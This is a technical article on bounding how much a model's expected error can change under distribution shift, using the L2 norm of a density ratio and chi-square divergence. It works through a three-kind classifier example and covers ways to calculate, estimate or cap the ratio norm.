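# Bounding the Change in a Model's Error Under Distribution Shift with Density-Ratio Norms and Concentration Inequalities

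## The problem and the quantities it uses

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to measure a machine-learning model's error and the data the model meets in use. If the new data overlap enough with the old, one can calculate an upper bound on the new error without collecting new labels (the correct outputs). The bound depends on the model's performance on the old data and on the size of the shift, measured by the L2 norm of a density ratio. A concentration inequality, which limits how far the average of a finite sample is likely to stray from its expectation, then makes it possible to state a bound that holds with a chosen probability.

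The reference distribution P is the distribution of the data on which someone measured the model's error. The shifted distribution Q is the distribution of the data on which people will use the model. The bound gives only an upper limit on the average error under Q, using what is known about the error under P and few or no labels from Q.

Labels are often missing in practice. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples: a bank confirms fraud only after an investigation or a chargeback, and loans default months after the lender's decision. Engineers watch the inputs for drift instead, but according to the same paper, drift metrics correlate only weakly with actual loss of performance. Medical imaging has a similar difficulty because hospitals differ in their equipment, scanning protocols and patients (Ma, Pathak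 and Wainwright, 2022, *Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression*). For general-purpose AI, benchmark results alone do not reliably predict behaviour in the real world, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

According to *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026), theoretical results in this area usually bound the error on the new data by the error on the old data plus some measure of the shift. Of the many measures researchers have tried, the L2 norm of the density ratio is among the simplest, and it doesn't require the model or the loss to be smooth.

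### A classifier with three kinds of input

Suppose a classifier meets common, uncommon and rare inputs. Under P their shares are 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. Under Q they are 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. The classifier gets 2% of the common inputs wrong, 8% of the uncommon ones and 40% of the rare ones, and these rates do not change between P and Q. Its average error is then:

- under P, 0.70 × 0.02 + 0.25 × 0.08 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.054
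- under Q, 0.60 × 0.02 + 0.30 × 0.08 + 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.076

Most of the 0.022 rise in error comes from the rare inputs, whose contribution doubles from 0.020 to 0.040. This example doesn't need a bound, because the three shares and three error rates give the error exactly. Images and loan applications don't divide neatly into three kinds, so their error can't be calculated this way. The example is useful because any bound can be compared with the true error, 0.076.

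### The error function and the density ratio

The bound concerns the average of an error function g. This function can be a loss such as squared error, or an indicator that equals 1 when the model makes a mistake and 0 otherwise. In the example, g is the error rate for each kind of input, which is 0.02, 0.08 or 0.40.

The function g can also be the difference between two models' outputs, as in *Generally-Occurring Model Change for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (Xu and Wu, 2024), where it is the old model's output minus the new model's. This difference matters because a counterfactual explanation tells a person what change to their data would have reversed a model's decision, and the advice is useless if the next version of the model decides differently. The paper bounds the average of g over samples from a shifted distribution, using the same norm as here and McDiarmid's inequality,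 a concentration inequality for independent samples.

For a finite set of inputs, the density ratio w(x) = Q(x)/P(x) is how many times more likely the input x is under Q than under P. The ratios in the example are 0.60/0.70 ≈ 0.857, 0.30/0.25 = 1.2 and 0.10/0.05 = 2. For continuous data, w is the Radon–Nikodym derivative dQ/dP, the function whose integral over any event A with respect to P equals Q(A).

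Such a function exists only if Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P, which means that every event with probability zero under P also has probability zero under Q. This condition can fail in credit scoring. *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, by Cortes, Mansour and Mohri, gives the example of lenders who know who defaulted only among the customers they accepted. If a lender always refused some type of applicant, then P gives that type probability zero. If the model is then used on all applicants, Q gives that type positive probability, so no density ratio exists.

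When w does exist, it converts averages under one distribution into averages under the other. The Q-average of g equals the P-average of w times g:

E_Q[g] = E_P[w·g]

In the example, the right-hand side is 0.70 × 0.857 × 0.02 + 0.25 × 1.2 × 0.08 + 0.05 × 2 × 0.40 = 0.076, as expected. Someone who knew w and g exactly would need no bound. In practice, a single limit on the overall size of w is often easier to defend than a value of w for every input.

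### The ratio norm

That number is the ratio norm κ, the L2 norm of w under P. Square the ratio, average the squares over P, and take the square root:

κ = √E_P[w²], and on a finite list κ² = Σ Q(x)²/P(x)

The notation κ comes from Xu and Wu, but the quantity is much older. Agapiou, Papaspiliopoulos and colleagues (2015), in *Importance Sampling*, make its square the key to how many samples importance sampling needs. (Importance sampling estimates averages under one distribution from samples of another.)

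Because w always averages to 1 under P, its variance there is κ² − 1. This variance is the chi-square divergence of Q from P, written χ²(Q‖P) or just χ². A variance cannot be negative, so κ is never below 1, and it equals 1 only when Q and P are the same distribution. For the example:

| Input | P | Q | w | g | P·w² | P·(w − 1)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.857 | 0.02 | 0.5143 | 0.0143 |
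| Uncommon | 0.25 | 0.30 | 1.2 | 0.08 | 0.3600 | 0.0100 |
| Rare | 0.05 | 0.10 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.2000 | 0.0500 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | | | κ² = 1.0743 | χ² = 0.0743 |

Taking the root gives κ = 1.0365. The table relies on the unstated assumption that, within each kind, the inputs have the same distribution under P and Q. Otherwise the grouping would hide part of the shift, since merging outcomes can lower a divergence of this type but never raise it.

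Information theorists express the same quantity as a Rényi divergence, a family of measures indexed by an order α. van Erven and Harremoës (2012), in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, collect the family's properties. For order 2 the definition reduces to D₂(Q‖P) = ln Σ Q(x)²/P(x), which is the logarithm of κ². Esposito and Mondelli (2023), in *Concentration without Independence via Information Measures*, state the general link between L^α norms of the Radon–Nikodym derivative and Rényi divergences, and setting α = 2 in it gives the same result. So three literatures share one number:

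κ² = 1 + χ²(Q‖P) = exp(D₂(Q‖P))

In the example, D₂ is 0.0717 and exp(0.0717) = 1.0743. The identities are useful mostly because they let us convert a known chi-square or order-2 Rényi divergence to κ in one step.

Suppose that Q is P restricted to a subset A of the inputs. Then κ² = 1/P(A), by a formula that van Erven and Harremoës give for conditional distributions. If the classifier ended up seeing only rare inputs, with P(A) = 0.05, κ² would be 1/0.05 = 20. *Conformalized Quantile Regression and Minimax Limits of Fixed-Score Calibration* (2026), a paper on calibrating prediction intervals under covariate shift, studies limits on accuracy using a similar case in which Q puts all its probability on one input and P gives that input probability 1/κ². On average, only m/κ² of m reference samples then fall on that input, and the rest are of no use.

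The identities assume absolute continuity, and a careless calculation can hide the fact that it fails. In an example from van Erven and Harremoës, P puts all its probability on the first of two outcomes and Q puts half on each. The divergence is infinite, because the second outcome has positive probability under Q and zero probability under P. Averaging the squared ratio over P alone counts only the first outcome, where the ratio is 1/2, and gives 1/4. That answer is easy to recognize as wrong, since κ² cannot be below 1. With more outcomes the wrong answer may look reasonable, and no amount of reference data will reveal the mistake.

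### Why rare inputs dominate

For a finite list of inputs, the chi-square divergence is the sum of (Q(x) − P(x))²/P(x), so each input's change in share is squared and then divided by its original share. In the example, the rare inputs make up 5% of P but contribute 0.0500 of the 0.0743 total, about two thirds. The common inputs contribute only 0.0143, although their share fell by ten percentage points, twice as much as the rare inputs' share rose.

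The effect gets much stronger as the starting share shrinks. For example, if an input makes up 0.01% of P and 1.01% of Q, its share rises by one percentage point, but its ratio is 101 and it adds 0.01²/0.0001 = 1 to χ², more than thirteen times the total for the running example.

Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one event. It ranks the two shifts in the opposite order, at 0.10 for the running example and 0.01 for the imagined one. *Closed-Form Noise Calibration Against Membership Inference for Random-Allocation DP-SGD* (Ertan and van Dijk, 2026), a paper on privacy in model training, uses the fact that total variation is at most half the square root of χ². There is no corresponding upper bound on χ² in terms of total variation, as the imagined shift shows.

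This sensitivity is partly a defect. If g lies between 0 and 1, moving one percentage point of probability can add at most 0.01 to the average error, however large the ratio, so a large κ is a poor estimate of harm. But the sensitivity also reflects a real gap in knowledge, because κ rises sharply when inputs that P rarely produces become common, and reference data contain very little evidence about those inputs.

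κ also carries no information about direction. Swap the error rates in the example, so that the classifier fails on 40% of common inputs and 2% of rare ones. The same shift then lowers the average error from 0.301 to 0.266, with κ unchanged. This may be one reason why drift metrics in general track performance so loosely.

A stricter condition caps the largest value of the ratio w instead of the average of w². Ma and colleagues study both conditions and show that if w never exceeds B, then κ² is at most B, because the P-average of w² equals the Q-average of w. In the example, B is 2 and κ² is 1.0743. For many ordinary pairs of distributions, w has no upper bound. Two normal distributions with equal spread and different means are one such pair, though their κ is still finite.

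### Covariate shift and concept shift

Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of inputs while the distribution of labels given inputs stays the same. The running example fits this description because the mix of inputs changes but the error rate on each kind of input does not.

Concept shift is a change in the distribution of labels given inputs, so the same input now tends to have a different correct label. It can raise the model's error even if the distribution of inputs stays the same.

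Which density ratio to use depends on whether the shift is covariate shift or concept shift. For an input x with label y, the full density ratio is the input ratio multiplied by Q(y|x)/P(y|x). Under covariate shift this extra factor is 1, so a κ computed from unlabelled inputs is correct. Under concept shift the factor is not 1, and its size cannot be determined from the inputs alone. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) similarly concludes that, for prediction sets (lists of candidate labels meant to contain the right one), if inputs and labels may shift together without restriction, unlabelled inputs can be used to describe the change in features but not to certify the quantities that depend on the missing labels. Chen and Xia add that the usual definition of concept shift fails where Q produces inputs outside the range of P,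 because P does not determine a label distribution there to compare with Q's.

One kind of shift is also easy to mistake for the other. Leest and colleagues give the example of a music streaming service with a model that predicts which subscribers will leave. If users listen less, recorded activity falls and more of them leave. If a database join fails, recorded activity also falls, because the system fills the missing counts with zeros, but users are no more likely to leave. Both look like covariate shift from the inputs alone. Leest and colleagues then estimated the model's F1 score, a standard summary of classifier accuracy, by reweighting old labelled data to match the new inputs. The estimate was off by 0.01 on average when behaviour had changed, but by 0.16 after an emulated join failure, where assuming that nothing had happened would have been off by only 0.09. Reweighting assumes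 covariate shift, which is false after a join failure, and a κ computed from the same inputs would rest on the same assumption.

### Swapped letters, and the order of work

Sources differ in which distribution they call P, which matters because χ² is not symmetric. Swapping the distributions in the example gives a χ² of 0.05 instead of 0.0743, which would make a bound look stronger than it is. Checking which distribution is in the denominator of the ratio helps avoid this error.

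| Source | Denominator (reference) | Numerator (shifted) | Their expression for κ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | P | Q | E_P[ρ²], with ρ the ratio |
| Ertan and van Dijk | P | Q | 1 + χ²(Q‖P) |
| Cortes and colleagues | Q | P | d₂(P‖Q) |
| van Erven and Harremoës | Q | P | exp(D₂(P‖Q)) |
| Agapiou and colleagues | π | μ | ρ |

Other symbols also vary in meaning. The letter ρ is the ratio in one row of the table and its second moment in another, and Ma and colleagues use κ for something unrelated. Cortes and colleagues take logarithms to base 2, so their D₂ for the example would be 0.1034. Raising 2 to that power gives the correct value of 1.0743, while raising e to it gives 1.109.

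With the letters fixed, building a guarantee goes in this order:

1. Choose the error function g.
2. Obtain the ratio norm κ, or a ceiling on it.
3. Bound the change in expected error from P to Q.
4. Add a sampling margin, because the error under P comes from a finite sample.
5. Test whether the bound is tight, meaning that some shift or model meeting the stated conditions attains it.

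## Bounding the change in expected error

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality turns the ratio norm into a bound on the new error. For any two functions a and b with finite mean squares,

(E_P[a·b])² ≤ E_P[a²] · E_P[b²]

For any number t, the average of (a − t·b)² cannot be negative. Setting t = E_P[a·b]/E_P[b²] and expanding the square proves the inequality.

Applying the inequality to w and g directly gives the uncentred bound. Subtracting their means first gives the centred bound, which is never larger and usually much smaller.

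### The uncentred bound

The derivation has three steps:

1. E_Q[g] = E_P[w·g], by the definition of the density ratio.
2. E_P[w·g] ≤ E_P[w·|g|], because w is never negative.
3. E_P[w·|g|] ≤ √E_P[w²] · √E_P[g²], by Cauchy–Schwarz.

The first factor in the last line is the ratio norm κ and the second is the root mean square of g under P, so

E_Q[g] ≤ κ · √E_P[g²]

*Novel Change of Measure Inequalities with Applications to PAC-Bayesian Bounds* (Ohnishi and Honorio, 2020) lists this inequality among many of the same type and calls it "multiplicative". There, P and Q are distributions over models instead of data, but the algebra is the same.

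In the running example, let g be 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. Then g² = g, so the mean square is the error under P, 0.054, and its square root is 0.232. Multiplying by κ = 1.0365 gives a bound of 0.241, more than three times the true error of 0.076.

Very little of that excess comes from the shift. With no shift, κ is 1 and the error is exactly 0.054, but the bound is still 0.232. Most of the excess comes from the square root, which makes the bound looser relative to the error as the model improves. A classifier with a 1% error rate could never get a bound below 10%, so the uncentred bound is close to useless for the error of a good classifier.

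### Why it suits differences between models

Xu and Wu apply the uncentred bound to the difference between an old model m and its replacement M. Setting g = m − M in the three steps above gives the expectation half of their deviation lemma, and the other half covers finite samples. In their setting, P is the data distribution and Q is the distribution of points sampled around a counterfactual explanation.

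The bound works better here, partly because the root mean square of m − M is a natural measure of how far apart two models are and shrinks to zero as their outputs converge. If the scores differ by 0.03 in root mean square under P, the shift in the running example can raise the average difference to at most 1.0365 × 0.03 = 0.031. The advantage disappears if g records only whether the two final decisions differ, because g is then 0 or 1 again and a 1% disagreement rate gives a root mean square of 0.1.

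The plain average of m − M would be a poor substitute for the root mean square, since positive and negative differences cancel. Suppose the new model scores half the inputs 0.1 higher and the other half 0.1 lower. The average difference is zero under P, but 0.1 under Q if Q contains only the second half. The root mean square is 0.1 under both distributions. Restricting Q to half the inputs gives κ = √2, so the bound is 0.1√2 ≈ 0.141.

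The difference between two models, m(x) − M(x), also depends only on the input, not the label, so the density ratio of the inputs is the right one to use even under concept shift.

Another reason Xu and Wu used this norm is that they found an earlier definition, by Faisal Hamman and colleagues, strict and hard to verify. That definition required the new model's output, averaged over the randomness of retraining, to equal the old output at every input. Xu and Wu require only that the expected L2 distance between the models be at most some δ, and that this distance rarely far exceeds its expectation. Neither definition limits the change in parameters, since large changes in parameters can barely change the outputs.

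Two models can agree and both be wrong, so a limit on their disagreement does not limit their error. *On f-Divergence Principled Domain Adaptation* (Wang and Mao, 2024) bounds the error under Q by the sum of the error under P, a divergence computed from disagreements between models, and the smallest combined error under P and Q that any single model in the class achieves. Computing the last term would require labels from Q.

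### The centred bound

Because w averages to 1 under P, w − 1 averages to 0. Multiplying it by a constant and averaging therefore gives nothing, and any constant C can be subtracted from g for free:

E_Q[g] − E_P[g] = E_P[(w − 1)·g] = E_P[(w − 1)·(g − C)]

Cauchy–Schwarz then gives

|E_Q[g] − E_P[g]| ≤ √χ² · √E_P[(g − C)²]

The last factor is smallest when C is the P-average of g, and it is then the standard deviation of g. So

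|E_Q[g] − E_P[g]| ≤ √(χ² · Var_P(g))

When Q = P, χ² is zero and the bound gives exactly the error under P.

For 0-1 loss in the running example, the variance is 0.054 × 0.946 = 0.0511 and the standard deviation is 0.226. The square root of χ² is 0.2726. Their product is 0.062, so the error under Q is at most 0.054 + 0.062 = 0.116, less than half the uncentred bound. The bound also limits how far the error can fall, but here the lower limit is negative and therefore uninformative.

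The centred bound always wins this comparison or ties. Write μ for the P-average of g and σ for its standard deviation. Cauchy–Schwarz applied to the pairs (1, √χ²) and (μ, σ) gives

μ + √χ² · σ ≤ √(1 + χ²) · √(μ² + σ²)

and the right-hand side is the uncentred bound. Someone who knows μ and σ separately should therefore use the centred version. If only the root mean square is available, as in Xu and Wu's definition, the least favourable split between μ and σ makes the two sides equal, so the uncentred bound gives nothing away.

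### Two directions and a free parameter

D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, prove the centred bound by the argument with the constant C. They compare the characteristics of people who received a treatment with those of people who did not. Neither group is naturally the reference, so they apply the argument in both directions and keep the smaller result:

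|E_Q[g] − E_P[g]| ≤ min{ √(χ²(Q‖P) · Var_P(g)), √(χ²(P‖Q) · Var_Q(g)) }

They then replace each χ² with a ceiling that follows from their assumption about overlap between the groups.

For 0-1 mistakes in the running example, the second expression is √(0.05 × 0.0702) = 0.059, slightly better than 0.062, but it is harder to use because the variance under Q depends on the unknown error q under Q. For 0-1 mistakes this variance is q(1 − q), so we can solve the inequality for q. This gives a limit of 0.129, which is worse than the 0.116 from the first expression.

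Another version replaces the product under the square root with a sum. For any λ > 0,

|E_Q[g] − E_P[g]| ≤ λ · χ² + Var_P(g)/(4λ)

This bound follows because √(u·v) is never more than λu + v/(4λ) for non-negative u and v. *Generalization Bounds for Causal Regression* (Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert, 2024) uses it to bound a model's error in predicting what would happen if everyone received a treatment, given outcomes only for those who did. The best choice, λ = √(Var_P(g)/(4χ²)), gives the centred bound again. For 0-1 mistakes in the running example, that λ is 0.415 and limits the change to 0.062, while λ = 1 gives a looser limit of 0.087.

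Ohnishi and Honorio include the λ = 1 version as a lemma. Csillag and colleagues object that the earlier paper's inequalities, unlike their own, do not become equalities when P = Q. The objection is correct for the uncentred bound and for the λ = 1 version, which still allows a change of a quarter of the variance when P = Q. It does not apply to the centred bound, which Ohnishi and Honorio also list in rearranged form.

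The sum is convenient because χ² and the variance appear in separate terms, so we can substitute an upper bound for each. In the causal application, the variance is taken over the full population, whose outcomes nobody observes. For a loss between 0 and M, Csillag and colleagues' finite-sample result therefore uses M²/4, the largest variance such a loss can have. This substitution keeps the bound valid but loosens it. In the running example, with the best λ, it would raise the limit on the change from 0.062 to 0.136.

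### χ² as the largest standardised change

Dividing the centred bound by the variance of g shows that the squared change in the average, measured against the variance, can never exceed χ². Taking the largest value over all functions g with finite, non-zero variance gives an identity:

χ²(Q‖P) = max over g of (E_Q[g] − E_P[g])² / Var_P(g)

The maximum occurs at g = w, where the change in the average and the variance both equal χ². Statisticians call this inequality the Hammersley–Chapman–Robbins bound. Its discoverers derived it around 1950 as a lower bound on the variance of an estimator, but here it gives an upper bound on the change in error.

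The identity also shows why the bound is loose: χ² is set by the function most sensitive to the shift, which is usually not the model's error. For 0-1 loss in the running example, the ratio on the right side of the identity is 0.022²/0.0511 = 0.0095, about an eighth of the χ² of 0.0743.

Weiss, Lancho and colleagues (2023) start from this identity in *A Bilateral Bound on the Mean-Square Error for Estimation in Model Mismatch*, taking g to be the squared error of an estimator designed for one distribution and used on another. Their first theorem uses the χ² between the two distributions of the squared error itself. That χ² is hard to calculate, so a corollary replaces it with the χ² between the distributions of the data. The bound still holds because processing data, like merging outcomes, never increases χ².

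In the running example, the distribution of mistakes has a χ² of 0.0095, for which the centred bound gives a change of exactly 0.022. However, calculating that χ² requires already knowing the error under Q. The χ² of the inputs is available, but it gives a looser bound of 0.062.

Restricting the set of functions can also reduce the divergence. Wang and Mao take the maximum only over rescaled disagreements between a given model and others in its class. The result never exceeds the full divergence, but their bound has an extra error term.

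Because the bound multiplies χ² by a variance, a large shift changes the expected error little if the error barely varies. Weiss and colleagues, for example, study an estimator that assumes normally distributed noise and depends on the data only through the average of N observations. If the noise were normal, the variance of the estimator's squared error would fall roughly as 1/N². Its mean squared error under the true distribution therefore still goes to zero even if the χ² between the true and assumed distributions of that average grows without limit, as long as χ² grows more slowly than N².

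### Averaging the error within groups

Users of the bound rarely control χ², so they influence the bound mainly through g, which they have some freedom to choose. A 0-1 mistake indicator varies because some kinds of input are harder than others and because, within each kind, the model gets some inputs right and others wrong. A change in the mix of kinds affects the average error only through the differences in difficulty between kinds.

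Replace the mistake indicator with the error rate for the kind of input, and call this function ḡ. Its average under P is still 0.054. If the error rates within kinds do not change, its average under Q is still 0.076. So the centred bound for ḡ is also a bound for the error, and its variance is smaller:

Var_P(g) = Var_P(ḡ) + average variance within kinds
0.0511 = 0.0070 + 0.0441

The variance falls by about 86%. The standard deviation drops from 0.226 to 0.083, and the bound on the change in expected error drops from 0.062 to 0.083 × 0.2726 = 0.0227. The true change is 0.022.

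| Choice of g | Root mean square | Standard deviation | Uncentred bound on error | Centred bound on change | Centred bound on error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0-1 mistake | 0.232 | 0.226 | 0.241 | 0.062 | 0.116 |
| Error rate of the kind | 0.099 | 0.083 | 0.103 | 0.0227 | 0.0767 |
| True value | | | 0.076 | 0.022 | 0.076 |

Other approaches to distribution shift use the same device. *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures* (2020) concerns the worst average loss over any subpopulation of a given size. The paper shows that when only the inputs may shift, one should average the expected loss given the input over the inputs where it is highest, and that averaging the highest raw losses is too conservative. For the classifier here, the worst 5% of cases by raw loss are all mistakes, so their average loss is 1, while the worst 5% by error rate given the input are the rare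 inputs, which have an average loss of 0.40.

Averaging requires an assumption, and the size of the groups determines how strong it is. In the finest grouping, each distinct input is its own group and ḡ(x) is the expected loss given x. *TRACE* (2026) averages this way to separate the effect of shifted inputs from the noise in labels, although it then measures the shift with a Wasserstein distance (how far probability mass must move to turn one distribution into the other) instead of χ². Averaging at this level assumes only covariate shift. However, it does not reduce the variance if each input has one correct label and the model is deterministic, because the 0-1 loss at x is then already equal to its expected value.

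Coarser groups remove more variance, but they require each group's average error to stay the same even if the mix of inputs within it changes. For example, merging the uncommon and rare inputs gives a group with an error rate of 13.3% under P, and the centred bound on the error under Q is then 0.065. The true error is 0.076, so the bound is false. It fails because rare inputs make up more of the merged group under Q, which raises the group's error rate to 16%. With a single group, the variance is zero and the bound allows no change in error, but only because using one group assumes that the error stays the same.

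The groups need to capture only the properties of the data that both shift between P and Q and affect the loss. *Mandoline* (Chen, Goel and colleagues, 2021) shows this for a method that estimates a model's performance from groups that users define with simple rules, such as whether a sentence contains the word "not". If users leave out a property that shifts and affects the loss, the estimate is biased.

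Ignoring irrelevant properties can also shrink the measured shift. In an example from Chen and colleagues, one feature lies between 0 and 1 under P and between −1 and 0 under Q, but has no effect on the loss. The two distributions do not overlap, so no density ratio exists for the full data. A ratio does exist for the remaining feature, and that is enough for the calculation. Grouping can therefore reduce both factors in the centred bound.

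Whether averaging adds an assumption depends on where the value of χ² came from. If it came from the shares of the three kinds, as in the running example, the 0.116 bound for 0-1 mistakes already assumes stable error rates, because changed rates would make the χ² for kinds and mistakes together larger than 0.0743. Averaging then requires no new assumption, so there is no reason to use 0.116 instead of the smaller bound that averaging gives.

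If 0.0743 is instead a ceiling on the shift in inputs and mistakes together, a shift within that ceiling could make mistakes 2.14 times as frequent across all three kinds, raising the average error to 0.116. The bound for 0-1 mistakes covers this case, unlike the bound for group error rates.

The group bound has so little slack that a small rise in an error rate can break it. If the error rate on rare inputs rises from 40% to 41%, the error under Q is 0.077, above the bound of 0.0767. A user who doubts that the rates are perfectly stable can add an allowance η to the bound, which then holds as long as no kind of input's error rate rises by more than η. With η = 0.02 the bound becomes 0.097, still below the bound of 0.116 from 0-1 mistakes. Choosing η requires knowledge of the application or some labels under Q.

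## Obtaining the ratio norm

Every bound so far needs a value for κ or χ². This is easy in the running example because we know all the shares. In practice, people calculate the norm from a description of the shift, estimate it from samples, or assume an upper bound on it. Estimation is the least safe, because estimates of κ tend to be too low and we often can't tell from the data how low. An estimate alone can't support a certificate, which is a statement that the error under Q is at most a given number with a stated probability.

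### Calculating it from a known shift

The simplest case is a change in how common each label is. If the inputs that go with each label keep the same distribution, the full density ratio is just Q(y)/P(y), and κ² is the sum of Q(y)²/P(y) over the labels. With two labels, where the frequency of one of them moves from p to q, this reduces to

χ² = (q − p)² / (p(1 − p))

If fraud rises from 1% to 3% of transactions, χ² is 0.0004/0.0099 = 0.040 and κ is 1.02. The arithmetic is simple, but it requires the new fraud rate, which is hard to estimate when labels arrive months late.

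Other shifts come from a new stream of inputs joining the old one. If a fraction ε of Q comes from a new distribution R and the rest still comes from P, then

χ²(Q‖P) = ε² · χ²(R‖P)

In the running example, a stream of only rare inputs has a χ² of 19 relative to P. If that stream makes up 10% of the new traffic and the rest follows P, the new traffic has a χ² of 0.1² × 19 = 0.19.

Mixing also works in the other direction. If a fraction α of the reference data comes from Q, then P gives every event at least α times the probability that Q gives it. So w and κ² are both at most 1/α. A team that draws 10% of its evaluation set from the intended deployment setting gets κ ≤ √10 ≈ 3.16, whatever the distributions are. But the team must label those inputs, and with enough labeled inputs it could measure the error under Q directly.

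For continuous inputs, the standard closed forms are for normal distributions. Let P be a standard normal distribution and let Q have the same spread but a mean d standard deviations away. Xu, Yu and Huang (2025), in *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios*, give the ratio for one input variable, which in this notation is w(x) = exp(d·x − d²/2). The P-average of exp(t·x) is exp(t²/2), so the P-average of w² is exp(2d² − d²) = exp(d²), and

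κ = exp(d²/2)

κ is 1.13 for a mean shift of half a standard deviation, 1.65 for one standard deviation, 7.4 for two and 90 for three. With several inputs, d is the length of the mean shift after transforming the inputs to be uncorrelated with unit variance.

The formula depends on the far tail of P. Multiplying w² by the density of P gives a normal curve centred at 2d, so for d = 3 most of κ² comes from inputs around six standard deviations out. A standard normal distribution puts about one draw in a billion that far out, and no realistic data set can confirm that P is still normal there. The formula is therefore defensible when the noise is normal by design, as in a simulation, but much less so when an analyst has fitted a normal curve to a histogram.

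A change in variance behaves worse. If P has variance 1 and Q has the same mean and variance s², then

κ² = 1/√(s²(2 − s²)) for s² < 2

and κ is infinite if s² is 2 or more. The reason is that w² grows like exp(x²(1 − 1/s²)), while the density of P falls only like exp(−x²/2). At s² = 1.5, κ is 1.07, and at 1.9 it is still only 1.51. So Q's variance must stay below twice P's, and near that limit a 5% error in the variance can be the difference between a mild κ and no bound at all.

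κ can be small even when the ratio is unbounded. In an example from Xu and colleagues, P is an exponential distribution with mean 1 and Q is a gamma distribution for which w(x) = x. This ratio has no maximum, but κ is only √2. The ratio is also known for some selection procedures, such as keeping the best of n outputs, which a later section covers.

### Estimating it from samples

If nobody can describe the shift, unlabelled inputs from P and Q still carry information about w. A common approach is to pool equal numbers of inputs from each and train a classifier to predict which distribution an input came from. Let c(x) be the predicted probability that x came from Q. The University of Pennsylvania's *Lecture 4* (2024) uses Bayes' rule to derive the ratio from such a classifier:

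w(x) = c(x) / (1 − c(x))

In the running example, a perfect classifier outputs c = 0.10/0.15 = 2/3 for rare inputs, which converts to the correct ratio of 2. Averaging the squared ratios over inputs from P then estimates κ².

The conversion is very sensitive when c is close to 1. Predictions of 0.99 and 0.999 give ratios of 99 and 999, so an error of less than one percentage point can change an input's contribution to κ² a hundredfold. Errors in the estimated ratio also bias reweighted averages, a separate problem covered in a later section.

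Least-squares fitting skips the classifier. Because E_P[r·w] = E_Q[r], any candidate function r satisfies

E_P[(r − w)²] = E_P[r²] − 2E_Q[r] + κ²

The last term doesn't depend on r, so minimising the first two terms on the right over samples fits r to w without anyone knowing w. Rearranging gives an expression for the norm:

κ² = (2E_Q[r] − E_P[r²]) + E_P[(r − w)²]

The bracket can be estimated from samples, but the last term, the mean squared error of r, can't. The bracket equals κ² minus this error, so it never exceeds κ². In the running example, where κ² is 1.074, a model too coarse to separate rare from uncommon inputs would give at most 1.048.

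Estimates of this kind are called variational. An f-divergence, such as χ², is an average under P of a convex function of w. *Bounds on Lp Errors in Density Ratio Estimation via f-Divergence Loss Functions* (Kitazawa, 2024) writes every f-divergence as a maximum over functions. With unlimited data, a better-fitting function raises the estimate toward the true divergence but never above it.

With limited data, the training loss can fail in the opposite direction. A flexible neural network can lower the loss by outputting huge values at the Q inputs in the training set, as if P and Q did not overlap. Kato and Teshima (2021) call this "train-loss hacking" in *Non-Negative Bregman Divergence Minimization for Deep Direct Density Ratio Estimation*. Capping the network's outputs doesn't help, because they tend to reach the cap. Their correction relies on an assumed upper limit on w, although a loose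 limit worked well in their experiments.

### What recent theory proves

Older theory mostly assumed that w is bounded above. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 drop this assumption, but each requires other assumptions instead.

Xu and colleagues prove nearly optimal rates for neural networks trained with least squares or a logistic loss. For least squares, the mean squared error of the estimated ratio under P shrinks like n^(−2β/(2β+k)), up to logarithmic factors, where k is the number of input dimensions and β measures the smoothness of w. With k = 20 and β = 2, the exponent is −1/6, so halving the error takes 64 times as much data. The proof requires w to have exponentially decaying tails under P, and they note that a shift in the mean of a normal distribution violates this condition.

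Liu and Guo (2026), in *Hellinger Decision Trees for Density Ratio Estimation*, prove a similar rate for boosted decision trees. Their result covers the model that the training algorithm returns, whereas much earlier theory covers an ideal minimiser of the loss. It assumes that the tails of both w and 1/w decay exponentially and that boosting makes steady progress at each step. *Local polynomial density ratio estimation* (2026) obtains optimal rates when w is smooth, even if the densities of P and Q are too irregular to estimate uniformly.

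*Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) has the most relevant result for a certificate, because its error bound holds with high probability and not just on average. The method first estimates the ratio of Q to a mixture of P and Q, which cannot exceed 1/α if Q makes up a fraction α of the mixture. It then truncates this estimate and converts it to an estimate of w. The theorem assumes that the P-average of w^m is at most a constant Ξ for some m above 2. However, the exponent in the error bound contains the factor 1 − 4/m, so the bound shrinks with more data only if m is above 4.

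Such a theorem could in principle give a ceiling on κ. If the estimate ŵ is within ε of w in root mean square under P, then κ is at most ε plus the root mean square of ŵ. But ε depends on constants that nobody knows in practice, including Ξ. Anyone who knew Ξ would already have a ceiling without estimating anything, because κ is at most Ξ^(1/m). Exponential tail conditions with known constants imply a ceiling in the same way. These theorems therefore cannot produce a ceiling from data alone, though they can tighten one that someone has already justified.

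### Why estimates can miss most of κ

κ is hard to estimate from samples even when w is known exactly. In the normal mean shift with d = 3, κ is 90, and most of κ² comes from values around six standard deviations from the mean of P. The largest of 10,000 draws from P is usually a little under four standard deviations from the mean. Averaging the exact values of w² over such a sample therefore typically gives an estimate of about 13 for κ.

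*Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) restates a result by Sourav Chatterjee and Persi Diaconis that the number of samples such averages need is roughly the exponential of a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For Q and P, this divergence is the Q-average of ln w. In this example the relevant divergence is between P and the normal curve centred at 2d, and equals 2d² = 18. This gives an order-of-magnitude estimate of exp(18), or about 66 million samples.

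A small group of inputs can cause the same failure even when the distributions aren't normal. Suppose a group has probability one in a million under P and 1% under Q. It adds 0.01²/0.000001 = 100 to κ², but a sample of 10,000 reference inputs has a 99% chance of containing no inputs from the group.

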